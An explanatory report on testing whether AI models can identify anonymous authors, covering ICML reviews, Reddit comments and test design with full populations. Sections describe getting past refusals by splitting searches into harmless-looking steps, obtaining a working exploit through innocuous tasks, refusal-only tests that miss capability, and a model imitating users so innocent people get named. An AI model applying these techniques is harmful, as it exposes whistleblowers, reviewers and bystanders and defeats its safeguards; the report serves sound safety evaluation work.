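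As with the split Reddit histories, these results came from matching posts to other posts on the same blog, which is probably easier than linking separate accounts. When the researchers looked for a different blog by the same author, accuracy was only about 12%. Letting the program decline to answer raised precision to over 50% but again halved recall, so it found about 6% of the authors.

### One text and no list

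Narayanan's program needed writing samples from every candidate. Desai's team gave the models no samples, no list of names and no web access. Each model had to give the author's name, or the username for a Reddit comment, along with its reasons and how confident it was.

The researchers sent the texts directly to the models through an API, the interface that programmers use. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model had quoted the email address of the account's owner, who had also written the text. Access to the email address would have invalidated any test on the researchers' own writing.

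The test covered 18,677 texts of six kinds. The table gives the share for which three of the models named the right author.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews for ICML 2020, never public | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% |
| Reviews contributed by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| Signed reviews from 47 journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% |
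| Papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% |

Naming any one of a paper's authors counted as correct, which makes that row look better than it would if the model had to name a particular author.

### Nearly every review from one conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest in its field, and its reviewers judge papers anonymously. The test used 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the right reviewer for 22.3% of the reviews, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, did so for 5.4%.

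These scores allow for abbreviated first names and missing or extra middle names. If the name has to match exactly, Fable's score drops from 55.5% to 50.2%. Desai and colleagues inspected the looser matches and found few wrong ones, so the higher figure is probably more accurate.

Because the data covers nearly the whole conference, nobody could have picked out the reviewers who were easiest to recognise. ICML's public list has 3,672 reviewers, not counting some who asked to be left off, and at least 330 of the people on it have no review in the data.

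The first version of the paper had only the 398 reviews by six researchers. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, quotes the paper's authors saying that a study of thousands of reviews was under way. Fable scored 56% on the six researchers and 55.5% on ICML, but the close agreement is largely luck, because another six people could easily have produced a very different average. A third of the 398 texts were meta-reviews, in which a senior person sums up the other reviews of a paper. Fable named the author of 31% of those and 68% of the ordinary reviews. Opus named the two most senior contributors for 66% of their ordinary reviews, and the other four for 23%.

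### A test that only the data's custodian could run

Hal Daumé, one of the paper's authors, was a program co-chair of ICML 2020 and already had access to the reviews and the reviewers' names. With approval from an ethics board, Daumé ran all the ICML experiments alone, and the other authors never saw the reviews. The companies that run the models received only the text of each review. Daumé kept the names and scored the answers locally.

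NIST protects its face photos in a similar way, but it runs the developers' software itself, whereas Daumé had to send the reviews to outside servers. For DeepSeek, Daumé used only hosts that retain no data, and the terms of the other services exclude the texts from training. If a company broke those terms, future models might learn from the test reviews.

Outsiders can't check the answer key or repeat the ICML test, but they could run the same prompt on reviews of their own. A test by another conference could be especially useful, because its organisers already know who wrote each review and could measure the risk to their reviewers without giving anyone the names.

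### What a list of names adds

ICML publishes its list of reviewers, so someone trying to identify a reviewer wouldn't have to rely on the model's memory. The researchers gave Fable the 3,672 names and told it to choose one. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%.

With the list, Fable could have scored at most 84.1%, because the remaining reviews were by people who weren't on it. When the author was on the list, Fable was right about 90% of the time (76.1 divided by 84.1). Without the list, its accuracy on those same reviews must have been between 47% and 66%, depending on how many of the unlisted reviewers it named correctly. The gain for listed reviewers was therefore between 25 and 44 percentage points, compared with 21 points overall.

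A shorter list removes wrong candidates, as in any other matching test. It probably also supplies the names of people the model has learned about but would not have named on its own.

Fable had to pick a name from the list even when the real reviewer had opted out. Anyone using a list like this should let the model answer that the author isn't on it.

An author who wants to know who rejected their paper could make a much shorter list of candidates. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Weinberg quotes, argues that so few people could have reviewed a given paper that their writing habits are enough to tell them apart. The ICML result makes this plausible, but the researchers didn't test a list limited to one paper's likely reviewers.

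At the other extreme, Gloire and Mitra gave models a paper's title and abstract and a list of five possible authors (*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, 2026). They counted a success if the true author was in a "suspect set", which could hold more than one name. A random set of three of the five names would include the author 60% of the time, so success on that test is weak evidence that a model could name an author without a list.

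### The pool is whoever the model remembers

Without a list, the candidate pool is everyone whose writing the model can recall. That pool includes any look-alikes the model knows, and it stays the same whether researchers test 200 texts or 15,000. This is why the sample of 2,000 ICML reviews gave almost exactly the same result as all 15,136.

But this pool leaves out authors the model doesn't know, just as the investigator's directory can leave out a forum user. The share of authors the model knows therefore works like the match prior, and the researchers set it when they choose whose texts to test.

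The pool can also grow without anyone adding names. For Reddit users who were only slightly familiar to Fable, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, though this group had only 19 accounts. Newer models also identify more people. Opus named the author of 17% of all the Reddit comments, and Fable, released less than two months later, named 31%.

### Active users and well-known authors

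The 69% accuracy that the paper's abstract gives for active Reddit users depends heavily on what counts as "active". Activity is the number of posts and comments the user made in the same forum between June 2025 and May 2026.

| Posts and comments in the year | Comments tested | Fable's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |
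| All | 1,258 | 31% |

Only 13% of the comments came from the most active group. Even the overall accuracy of 31% gives active users extra weight, because they contributed more comments to the sample. If each user counts equally, accuracy is 24%. Fable named 26% of the 860 users at least once. For the half of the sample with 50 or fewer posts and comments, its accuracy was 12%, which is probably a better guide to the risk for an occasional user.

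The choice of comments also made the task easier. Each comment had at least 200 words and came from one of 32 forums that Claude had suggested as likely to have long posts. Accuracy was 79% in a forum about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology. But the researchers left out comments that contained the username, links to personal pages or sensitive disclosures, which may have made the task harder.

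Another problem with the Reddit test is that the model names the account that posted a comment, which Reddit already shows. An investigator would want to know who was behind a throwaway account or an unsigned text somewhere else, and accuracy could be much lower there. Narayanan's team avoided this problem by testing on separate blogs. A username also isn't a real name, so the investigator would still have to find the person behind it.

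Public peer reviews show an equally large difference between groups. Fable named the author of 78% of reviews from the *Nature* family of journals, which tend to use prominent experts. It named the author of 21% of all 1,559 public reviews, or about 18% excluding the 90 from *Nature*-family journals. All these reviewers had let the journal publish their names. Weinberg observes that academics who give up their anonymity are usually senior and secure, so people who sign their reviews may be easier to recognise than those who don't.

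Fable identified every fiction author with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but it correctly attributed only 4% of the stories by authors with no profile there.

### Asking the model whom it knows

The researchers could not inspect the models' training data, so they asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name or username from 0 to 3. They gave the model only the name or username and averaged two answers.

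These ratings predicted accuracy well. Fable named the reviewer for 76% of ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it gave the right username in all five repeated runs for 93% of comments by its most familiar users, compared with 0.4% for users it didn't know. Familiarity also predicted whether Opus would recognise a Reddit user, and did so better than the user's activity.

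A tester could use the ratings to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Opus named 43.6% of comments by Reddit users it knew, meaning those it rated at least 1.5, and 4.2% of comments by everyone else. It knew the users behind 32% of the comments. Suppose it knew only 5% of the people in some larger group. If its accuracy for each kind of user stayed the same, its overall accuracy would be

0.05 × 43.6% + 0.95 × 4.2% ≈ 6%

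compared with 16.8% in the sample. Rating names is cheap, so a tester could do this for a large group without having to collect texts from everyone. The estimate would still be off if the larger group differed in other ways, for example by writing shorter comments.

A low rating doesn't mean that a person is safe. Argon got 126 Reddit comments right, and 70 of them were by users it had rated below 1.5. Each low-rated user was hard to find, but there were enough of them to account for most of its successes.

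### How far to trust a confident answer

The models nearly always give a name, so most of their answers are wrong. An attacker could keep only the answers the model is confident in. These figures combine the stories, papers, Reddit comments and public reviews, but exclude the ICML reviews.

| Model | All answers right | Answers with at least 25% stated confidence | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|
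| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27% | 25% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 18% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15% | 27% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11% | 16% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 72% | 7% |

With Fable, keeping only these answers removes about 95% of the wrong names but only a fifth of the right ones, leaving a recall of about 22% at 87% precision. Fable was underconfident, so these answers were much more likely to be right than a stated "25%" suggests.

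That precision depends on the mix of texts, half of which were public reviews. As in the account-linking tests, precision would be lower for people who are harder to recognise, unless confident mistakes also became rarer.

Desai and colleagues also report that 0.3% of Fable's answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of 80% or more, and conclude that its confident answers are right almost every time. The 0.3% is a share of all answers, so it isn't the error rate among the confident ones. If 3% of the answers were that confident, one in ten of those would be wrong.

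Repeating the test is another way to check an answer. Fable gave the same answer in all five runs for about a third of the Reddit comments. Those answers were right 77% of the time, compared with its usual 31%, but they were less accurate than its confident answers across the four kinds of text.

A forger could also mislead the model into naming an innocent person as the author, much as the impersonators on Facebook copied other people's names and photos. The researchers had Opus imitate 565 Reddit users, given only their usernames and forums. For 45% of the users it knew well and had already identified from real comments, Opus attributed at least one imitation to the user being imitated.

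### Memorised texts, topics and self-citations

A model could get the right answer by remembering the text. This is almost impossible for the private reviews, because the reviewers' names had never been public. For the other tests, the researchers used texts published after 22 September 2026, the day Opus came out. Fable came out in November, after they had collected the data, but its stated knowledge cutoff is June. Its training could still have included a small amount of material from after June, so the check is stronger for Opus, which also identified many authors.

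Knowing who works on a topic explains only part of the results. Opus correctly named a paper's reviewer 2% of the time from the paper's title and abstract, and 28% of the time from the review itself. Topic mattered much more for research papers. Opus named at least one author for 53% of 34 papers from the title and abstract alone, and for 76% from the full text.

Reviewers sometimes reveal who they are by citing their own work. Fable named 80% of the public reviewers who did this and 17% of those who didn't. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so removing these citations would greatly protect a few reviewers but barely change the overall result.

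### Reviews that an AI wrote or polished

The detection program Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 public reviews as AI-written, and Fable named the reviewer for only 3.5% of these. The paper's main results for public reviews and research papers leave out texts labelled as AI-written, which raises Fable's accuracy on public reviews from 21% to 39%.

The higher figure is the right one for judging whether Fable can recognise a person's own writing. The lower figure is a better estimate of the share of current reviewers Fable could unmask, because letting an AI write a review may keep the reviewer anonymous.

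The ICML reviews date from 2020, before reviewers had modern language models. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, describes an experiment at ICML 2026, which had more than 17,000 reviewers. Some reviewers were told not to use a language model, and others could use one in limited ways. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers in the first group said they had used one anyway.

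Rewriting a review with AI makes its author harder to identify. When the researchers had Argon disguise the style of the six contributors' reviews, Opus's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16%. Its accuracy fell less on Reddit comments, from 17% to 10%, and hardly changed on papers, probably because their content still indicated who wrote them.

The 2020 reviews may also be easier to attribute because the models have had six more years of the reviewers' publications to learn from, including those of reviewers who were students at the time. A student writing a first review today has published much less for a model to learn from. The 55.5% therefore can't be applied directly to ICML 2026, even though the test covered nearly everyone who reviewed in 2020.

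### Refusals prevent more wrong names than right ones

Fable declined to answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through the API, but gave no answer for 323 of them through Claude Code. To study the difference, the researchers ran the same prompt both ways on 500 public reviews and 500 Reddit comments. This set had more familiar authors than the full sample.

| Fable's answers on 1,000 texts | API | Claude Code |
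|---|---|---|
| Right names | 315 | 242 |
| Wrong names | 607 | 233 |
| Precision | 34% | 51% |

In Claude Code, Fable gave 62% fewer wrong names but only 23% fewer right ones, so its refusals protected people from false accusations more than they protected authors from being found. Its most common reason for refusing was the harm of naming the wrong person. The refusals also made the names it did give more reliable, which would help someone trying to unmask an author. A safety test that counted only refusals would not measure either effect.

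## Whether safety tests of AI models should use full populations

A refusal test shows how a model responds when someone asks it to identify a person, while a capability test shows whether the model could identify them. Only a capability test needs a pool of candidates, so whether to use full populations matters only if developers run capability tests.

### What developers test now

The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, published on 1 September, includes tests on biological weapons, hacking and influence campaigns, but none of whether the model can work out who someone is. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the November card for the next version, and the main headings are the same. The headings may not mention every test, and Anthropic's cards don't show what OpenAI, Google DeepMind or government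 institutes test, or what the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires.

The closest tests in the September card are conversations about "tracking and surveillance". Staff describe a user with a harmful goal, an older Claude model plays that user over several turns, and Anthropic counts how often the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. A second set, about influence operations, includes users who want to profile dissidents and activists. A model that always refused would get a perfect score on both sets, even if it could name the target immediately.

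Refusal rates also depend on which product people use to reach the model. Given single harmful requests in 16 policy areas, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.7% of the time through the API and 99.5% on Anthropic's own site, where it also receives the company's safety instructions.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to refuse to identify people from their voices, although the model could still say who a famous quotation came from. ConductAtlas, a site that records technology companies' policies, reproduces the system card passage that describes this.

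Wen and Li showed that an agent that refuses to name someone may still be able to find them. When they told agents to protect privacy, some set-ups never named the right person, but that person still appeared in the search results for up to 62% of the interviews. Across the study, agents that had the right person in their results named them more than 88% of the time.

An attacker can also hide the purpose of a request. Lermen and colleagues report that Li got past safeguards by splitting the search for the scientists into steps that looked harmless. Their own system only summarises, searches and ranks, and they doubt that companies could detect such use. Outside testers found a similar weakness in Fable 5.1 when they asked it for help with hacking. They gave it innocuous tasks without revealing the target, and in four of ten sessions they got a working exploit, though only with help from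 a weaker model.

A capability test should therefore use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Anthropic already makes "helpful-only" versions without safeguards and used one in its test of influence campaigns.

### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Candidates | Look-alikes | Queries without a match | People tested | Change in result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter to Facebook | 850 random profiles, then about 320 similarly named ones per user | Left out, then kept | Only in a separate test | Fairly ordinary users, found by email address | Recall at 95% precision fell from over 90% to 15%, or 19% after retraining |
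| Faces | 10 strangers, then a million | More as the pool grew | None, though NIST includes them | Celebrities | FaceNet fell from about 95% to 70.5%, but a newer algorithm missed only 0.12% among 12 million mugshots |
| Patent inventors | Labelled inventors only, then the whole database | Left out, then kept | Not applicable | Inventors drawn at random from patents | Precision fell from nearly 100% to 88% |
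| Phone locations | 100,000 people, then a million | More as the pool grew | None | Phone users | The share singled out by three points fell from 98% to 93% |
| Language models linking accounts | 1,000 Hacker News accounts, then 89,000 | Mostly left out, then kept | None in this test | Users who had linked to LinkedIn | Recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55% |
| Interview transcripts | The whole web | Kept | Unknown | Scientists who described past research | Nine identified, which is 27% of those searched for or 7% of all the scientists |
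| Authors named from memory | Everyone the model remembers | Kept if the model knows them | Authors the model doesn't know | Reddit users | 69% accuracy for the most active users, 31% for all comments |

The drop was five percentage points for phone locations and more than 70 for Twitter and Facebook, so a tester can't correct a small test by subtracting a standard amount. In the last two cases, the candidates were realistic from the start, and the result depended on which people the researchers counted. A larger pool therefore solves only part of the problem for AI models.

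### Who gets named by mistake

A small closed-set test misses most of the wrong names a matcher would give. In the earlier example, the matcher's precision was 91% when every query had a match and 20% when only one in 100 did.

A matcher's mistakes can harm the people it wrongly names, because an employer or an online mob may act without checking the match. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a false match. A defender of small tests could reply that a safety test can ignore mistakes because they make a matcher less useful to an attacker. That is reasonable if the attacker checks every name before acting.

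A small test therefore overstates the danger to people who post anonymously, which errs on the side of caution, but it understates the danger to bystanders.

### Comparing models

Leaving out unmatched queries can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model A correctly identifies 60% of people who have a match and names someone for 2% of queries that have no match. Model B identifies 50% and names someone for 0.1%. Neither gives a wrong name when there is a match. A closed-set test ranks A higher. But when one query in 100 has a match, 23% of the names A gives are correct, compared with 83% for B, so B is much better suited to mass searches.

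There is little evidence of how often small tests rank real systems in the wrong order. In the experiment with 400 face photos, the worse program came out ahead on 66% of the small benchmarks. Goga and colleagues found that two classifiers that seemed equally good on a random sample performed very differently when tested on look-alikes. When Lermen and colleagues enlarged the Hacker News pool, their full system stayed ahead of the simpler one and its lead grew. None of the seven cases includes a ranking of several AI models in both a small pool and a large one.

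Developers also want to compare each model with its predecessors. Anthropic notes that its scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it has updated the tests. Changing the size of the candidate pool would also make scores hard to compare. Rocher and colleagues suggest using their scaling law to compare results from pools of different sizes, but the law is typically off by about ten points for machine-learned matchers, which could be more than the difference between two models.

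A full population is not ideal for comparing models either, because it keeps changing. If an agent identifies more people in 2027 than in 2026, the cause could be a better model, a better search engine or new pages on the web. A fixed pool avoids this problem, but models may learn its contents in training or become so good that they all get the same score. A tester could use a fixed pool to compare models and a current, realistic one to estimate the danger.

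### Should a safety test err high?

Developers may prefer a test that overstates the danger to one that understates it. Anthropic grades responses to harmful requests conservatively, so a response that discourages drug use can still count as a failure if it includes practical details. By the same reasoning, developers might accept a test that uses a random pool of 1,000 candidates and people who had linked their own accounts, since both choices tend to inflate recall. A model that did badly even on this test would pose little risk to ordinary users of a large network.

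That conclusion holds only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. A weak prompt, a single attempt or the wrong choice of model can make the result too low. In one of Wen and Li's tests, 12 set-ups together found more people than the best one did alone. If the pool raises a result and poor prompting lowers it, the tester can't know whether the result is too high.

A high score on an easy test is also hard to interpret. The leading face-recognition algorithms of 2015 scored above 95% with only ten strangers in the pool, so a test that small could barely distinguish them. Anthropic had this problem with its influence-campaign test. The model scored in the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the score seemed to have reached the limit of what the test could measure.

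Overstating the danger is also a problem if it leads to stricter safeguards, which can block harmless uses of identity matching, such as working out which inventor holds which patents. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards and accepts that they will block some harmless requests.

A sensible approach would be to start with a small, easy test and clear any model that does badly on it despite a serious effort to get good results. A model that does well would then need a realistic test. Today's best models already need one, since they can link accounts among tens of thousands of candidates and name authors without being given a list of names to choose from.

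### Small groups and rare victims

Attackers don't always have to search a whole network. A company looking for a whistleblower has a staff list, and a scientist whose paper was rejected may be able to name a few dozen possible reviewers. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable the conference's list of reviewers, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. A test with a million candidates would understate the danger in cases like these.

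But the tester should use real groups, such as 200 people with the same employer, rather than a random sample. For the whistleblower, the full population is the staff, and colleagues are more alike than strangers. In the opening example, one clue was a job in insurance. That clue would rule out nearly everyone among 200 random users of a social network, but it wouldn't narrow the search if the attacker already knew that the author worked at a particular insurance company.

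Percentages can also make serious harm look small. A recall of 1% among a million anonymous users means 10,000 people are exposed, and one exposed dissident may be enough to justify a safeguard. People also can't easily undo the exposure because, as Desai and colleagues note, deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models already trained on them.

A random sample of the whole population may miss the people who would be harmed most by being identified. If being identified would put one user in 1,000 in serious danger, a random sample of 400 has only about a one in three chance of including any of these users. Testers should study such people separately, with volunteers where possible, and report the expected number of people exposed as well as the percentage.

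### Cost and privacy

Most researchers can't test against a whole network. Goga and colleagues considered it impractical to obtain complete data, and they collected look-alikes only for Twitter and Facebook because the work was so laborious. Most of the extra effort goes into finding the look-alikes, not running the test, which had fewer than half as many pairs of profiles to compare as the random one.

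Costs also depend on the kind of matcher. The web agent used by Lermen and colleagues cost $1 to $4 per person, and their agent experiments cost less than $2,000 in total. Asking a model to name an author from memory should be much cheaper. For a similar prompt, which asks GPT-6.1 Sol whether a human or an AI wrote a text, Desai and colleagues put the cost at $27 per 1,000 documents.

Privacy is a harder problem because measuring recall on real accounts requires a list of anonymous accounts and their owners, which is what an attacker wants. Lermen and colleagues withheld their data and code because they thought releasing them would do too much harm. They also avoided testing on truly pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit users. Picking such users at random and identifying them would violate their privacy, even if the purpose were to measure the threat to privacy.

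Most parts of the test don't need a list of real identities. The look-alikes can remain anonymous as long as the tester knows that they aren't the right person. When a query has no match, the tester only has to know that the account's owner isn't in the pool. The tester can also create a known match by splitting one account in two, which reveals nobody's name. Real identities are needed only to measure recall across separate accounts, and about 400 consenting people would be enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. These volunteers would probably differ from people who refused to take part.

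### Which parts of the practice carry over

| Part of the practice | Matching in a fixed pool | Agents that search the web | Naming authors from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep look-alikes | Yes, but the tester must find them | Already present | Present if the model knows them |
| Include unmatched queries | Yes, by removing the true match | Difficult | Yes, with texts by unpublished writers |
| Weight the people tested | Yes | Yes | Yes, with help from familiarity ratings |
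| Try several pool sizes | Yes | No | Only by supplying lists of names |
| Test representative people | Difficult | Difficult | Possible when an organisation holds the names |
| Let an independent party hold the data | Yes | Only the answer key | Yes, if the model's host keeps no data |

Searching for similar names was a good way to find look-alike accounts on Twitter and Facebook, but a language model may use anything in a person's posts. A tester could instead collect the accounts whose descriptions are most similar to the query's. But a pool picked by only one system may leave out people whom another model would confuse with the query account's owner. Combining the shortlists of several systems and adding some random accounts would reduce this risk.

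A tester can easily create unmatched queries in a fixed pool by removing the true match, but nobody can remove a person from the web. Even after Wen and Li blocked results from one Reddit forum, the rest of the web still held information about their subjects. A tester could write interviews with invented people, for whom any name would be wrong. The details would have to fit together plausibly, or an agent might decline to name anyone for that reason alone. Volunteers with almost no online presence are another option, though they are unlikely to be typical.

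For tests of memory, a tester could use new essays by students who have published nothing. Desai and colleagues told the models to give their best answer even when unsure, so nearly every unmatched query in their test would get a wrong name. A tester should instead let the model decline, or count only answers given with enough confidence.

Weighting works for all three kinds of matcher. A tester can study extra people from the groups that matter most, such as very active users, as long as they weight each group by its real share of the population when calculating the overall result.

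Testing several pool sizes shows how quickly accuracy falls as the pool grows. In their Reddit experiment, Lermen and colleagues built each larger pool by adding people to a smaller one and always kept the true match. They repeated the random draw three times for their strongest system and five times for the cheaper classical method. Testers can't shrink the web in this way. They could give a model that works from memory lists of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 names, but that would measure how well the model chooses from a list.

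Random sampling can't make a group representative if most people with something to hide won't take part. The ICML study showed that organisations that already know who wrote their texts can avoid this problem, because they don't have to ask people to reveal themselves. Few organisations hold this data, and it covers only their own members or reviewers.

Anthropic runs most of its tests itself but also brings in outside evaluators. An independent institute could hold the identity data, much as NIST holds face photos, and run different companies' models on it. This would keep the answers from developers and make the results easier to compare. But when testing a web agent, the institute could keep the names secret but not the clues about people, because the agent sends those to search engines.

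### A worked test design

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could identify people in a mass search. The tester sets a standard of 90% precision and 50% recall when one query in 100 has a match.

Out of 10,000 queries, 100 have a match, and the model must name 50 of those correctly. It can then give at most about 5.6 wrong names and still reach 90% precision. If none of the wrong names are for the 100 queries with a match, the model can give a name for at most about 5.6 of the other 9,900, or 0.056%.

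With *T* for recall, *M* for the share of matched queries that get a wrong name and π for the match prior, the highest rate of false answers to unmatched queries is

*F* = π(*T*/9 − *M*) / (1 − π)

The 9 comes from the requirement of 90% precision, which allows one wrong name for every nine right ones.

By the rule of three, the tester needs about 5,300 unmatched queries without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.056%. Each query should come from a different person, because a model that is wrong about one of a person's texts may well be wrong about the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that seeing no failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

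The required number grows quickly as matches become rarer. The costs below assume one to four dollars per query, as for the web agent.

| Share of queries with a match | Highest allowed rate of false answers | Unmatched queries needed without an error | Cost at $1–4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.62% | 480 | $480–1,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.056% | 5,300 | $5,300–21,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0056% | 54,000 | $54,000–216,000 |
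| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00056% | 540,000 | $540,000–2.2 million |

A large AI company can afford a test for a match prior of 1 in 100. The cost rises about tenfold with each further row of the table, so the tester should choose a prior that fits a realistic attack. A company searching its own staff for a whistleblower might have a prior close to 1, while someone running millions of accounts through the system might have a prior below 1 in 1,000.

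The assumption that matched queries never get a wrong name is optimistic. If the tester also ran 400 matched queries and saw no wrong names, the true rate of wrong names could still be as high as 0.75%. Allowing for that raises the number of unmatched queries needed to about 6,200. If 5% of matched queries got a wrong name, the tester would need about 53,000 unmatched queries. If more than 5.6% did, those mistakes alone would bring precision below 90%, however many unmatched queries the tester ran.

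The tester has to set the confidence threshold using separate queries before the test begins. Otherwise, they could raise it just above the highest-scoring mistake and report zero errors. The pool must also contain realistic look-alikes, because a model that correctly refuses 5,300 times in an easy pool could still make many mistakes in a hard one.

Requiring zero errors would also fail many models that meet the standard. A model with half the allowed error rate would have a 22% chance of completing 5,300 queries without a mistake. With about 35,000 queries, the tester could allow up to 12 mistakes and still have 95% confidence in the result, and the same model would pass 82% of the time.

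Showing that a model doesn't meet the standard takes far fewer queries. At the highest allowed error rate, the chance of three or more false answers in 1,000 unmatched queries is about 2%. A tester who planned a first round of 1,000 and saw three false answers could therefore conclude that the model doesn't meet the standard at that threshold. An attacker could still use a stricter threshold and accept lower recall. To support a claim of 90% precision at 10% recall with the same match prior, the tester would need about 27,000 unmatched queries without an error.
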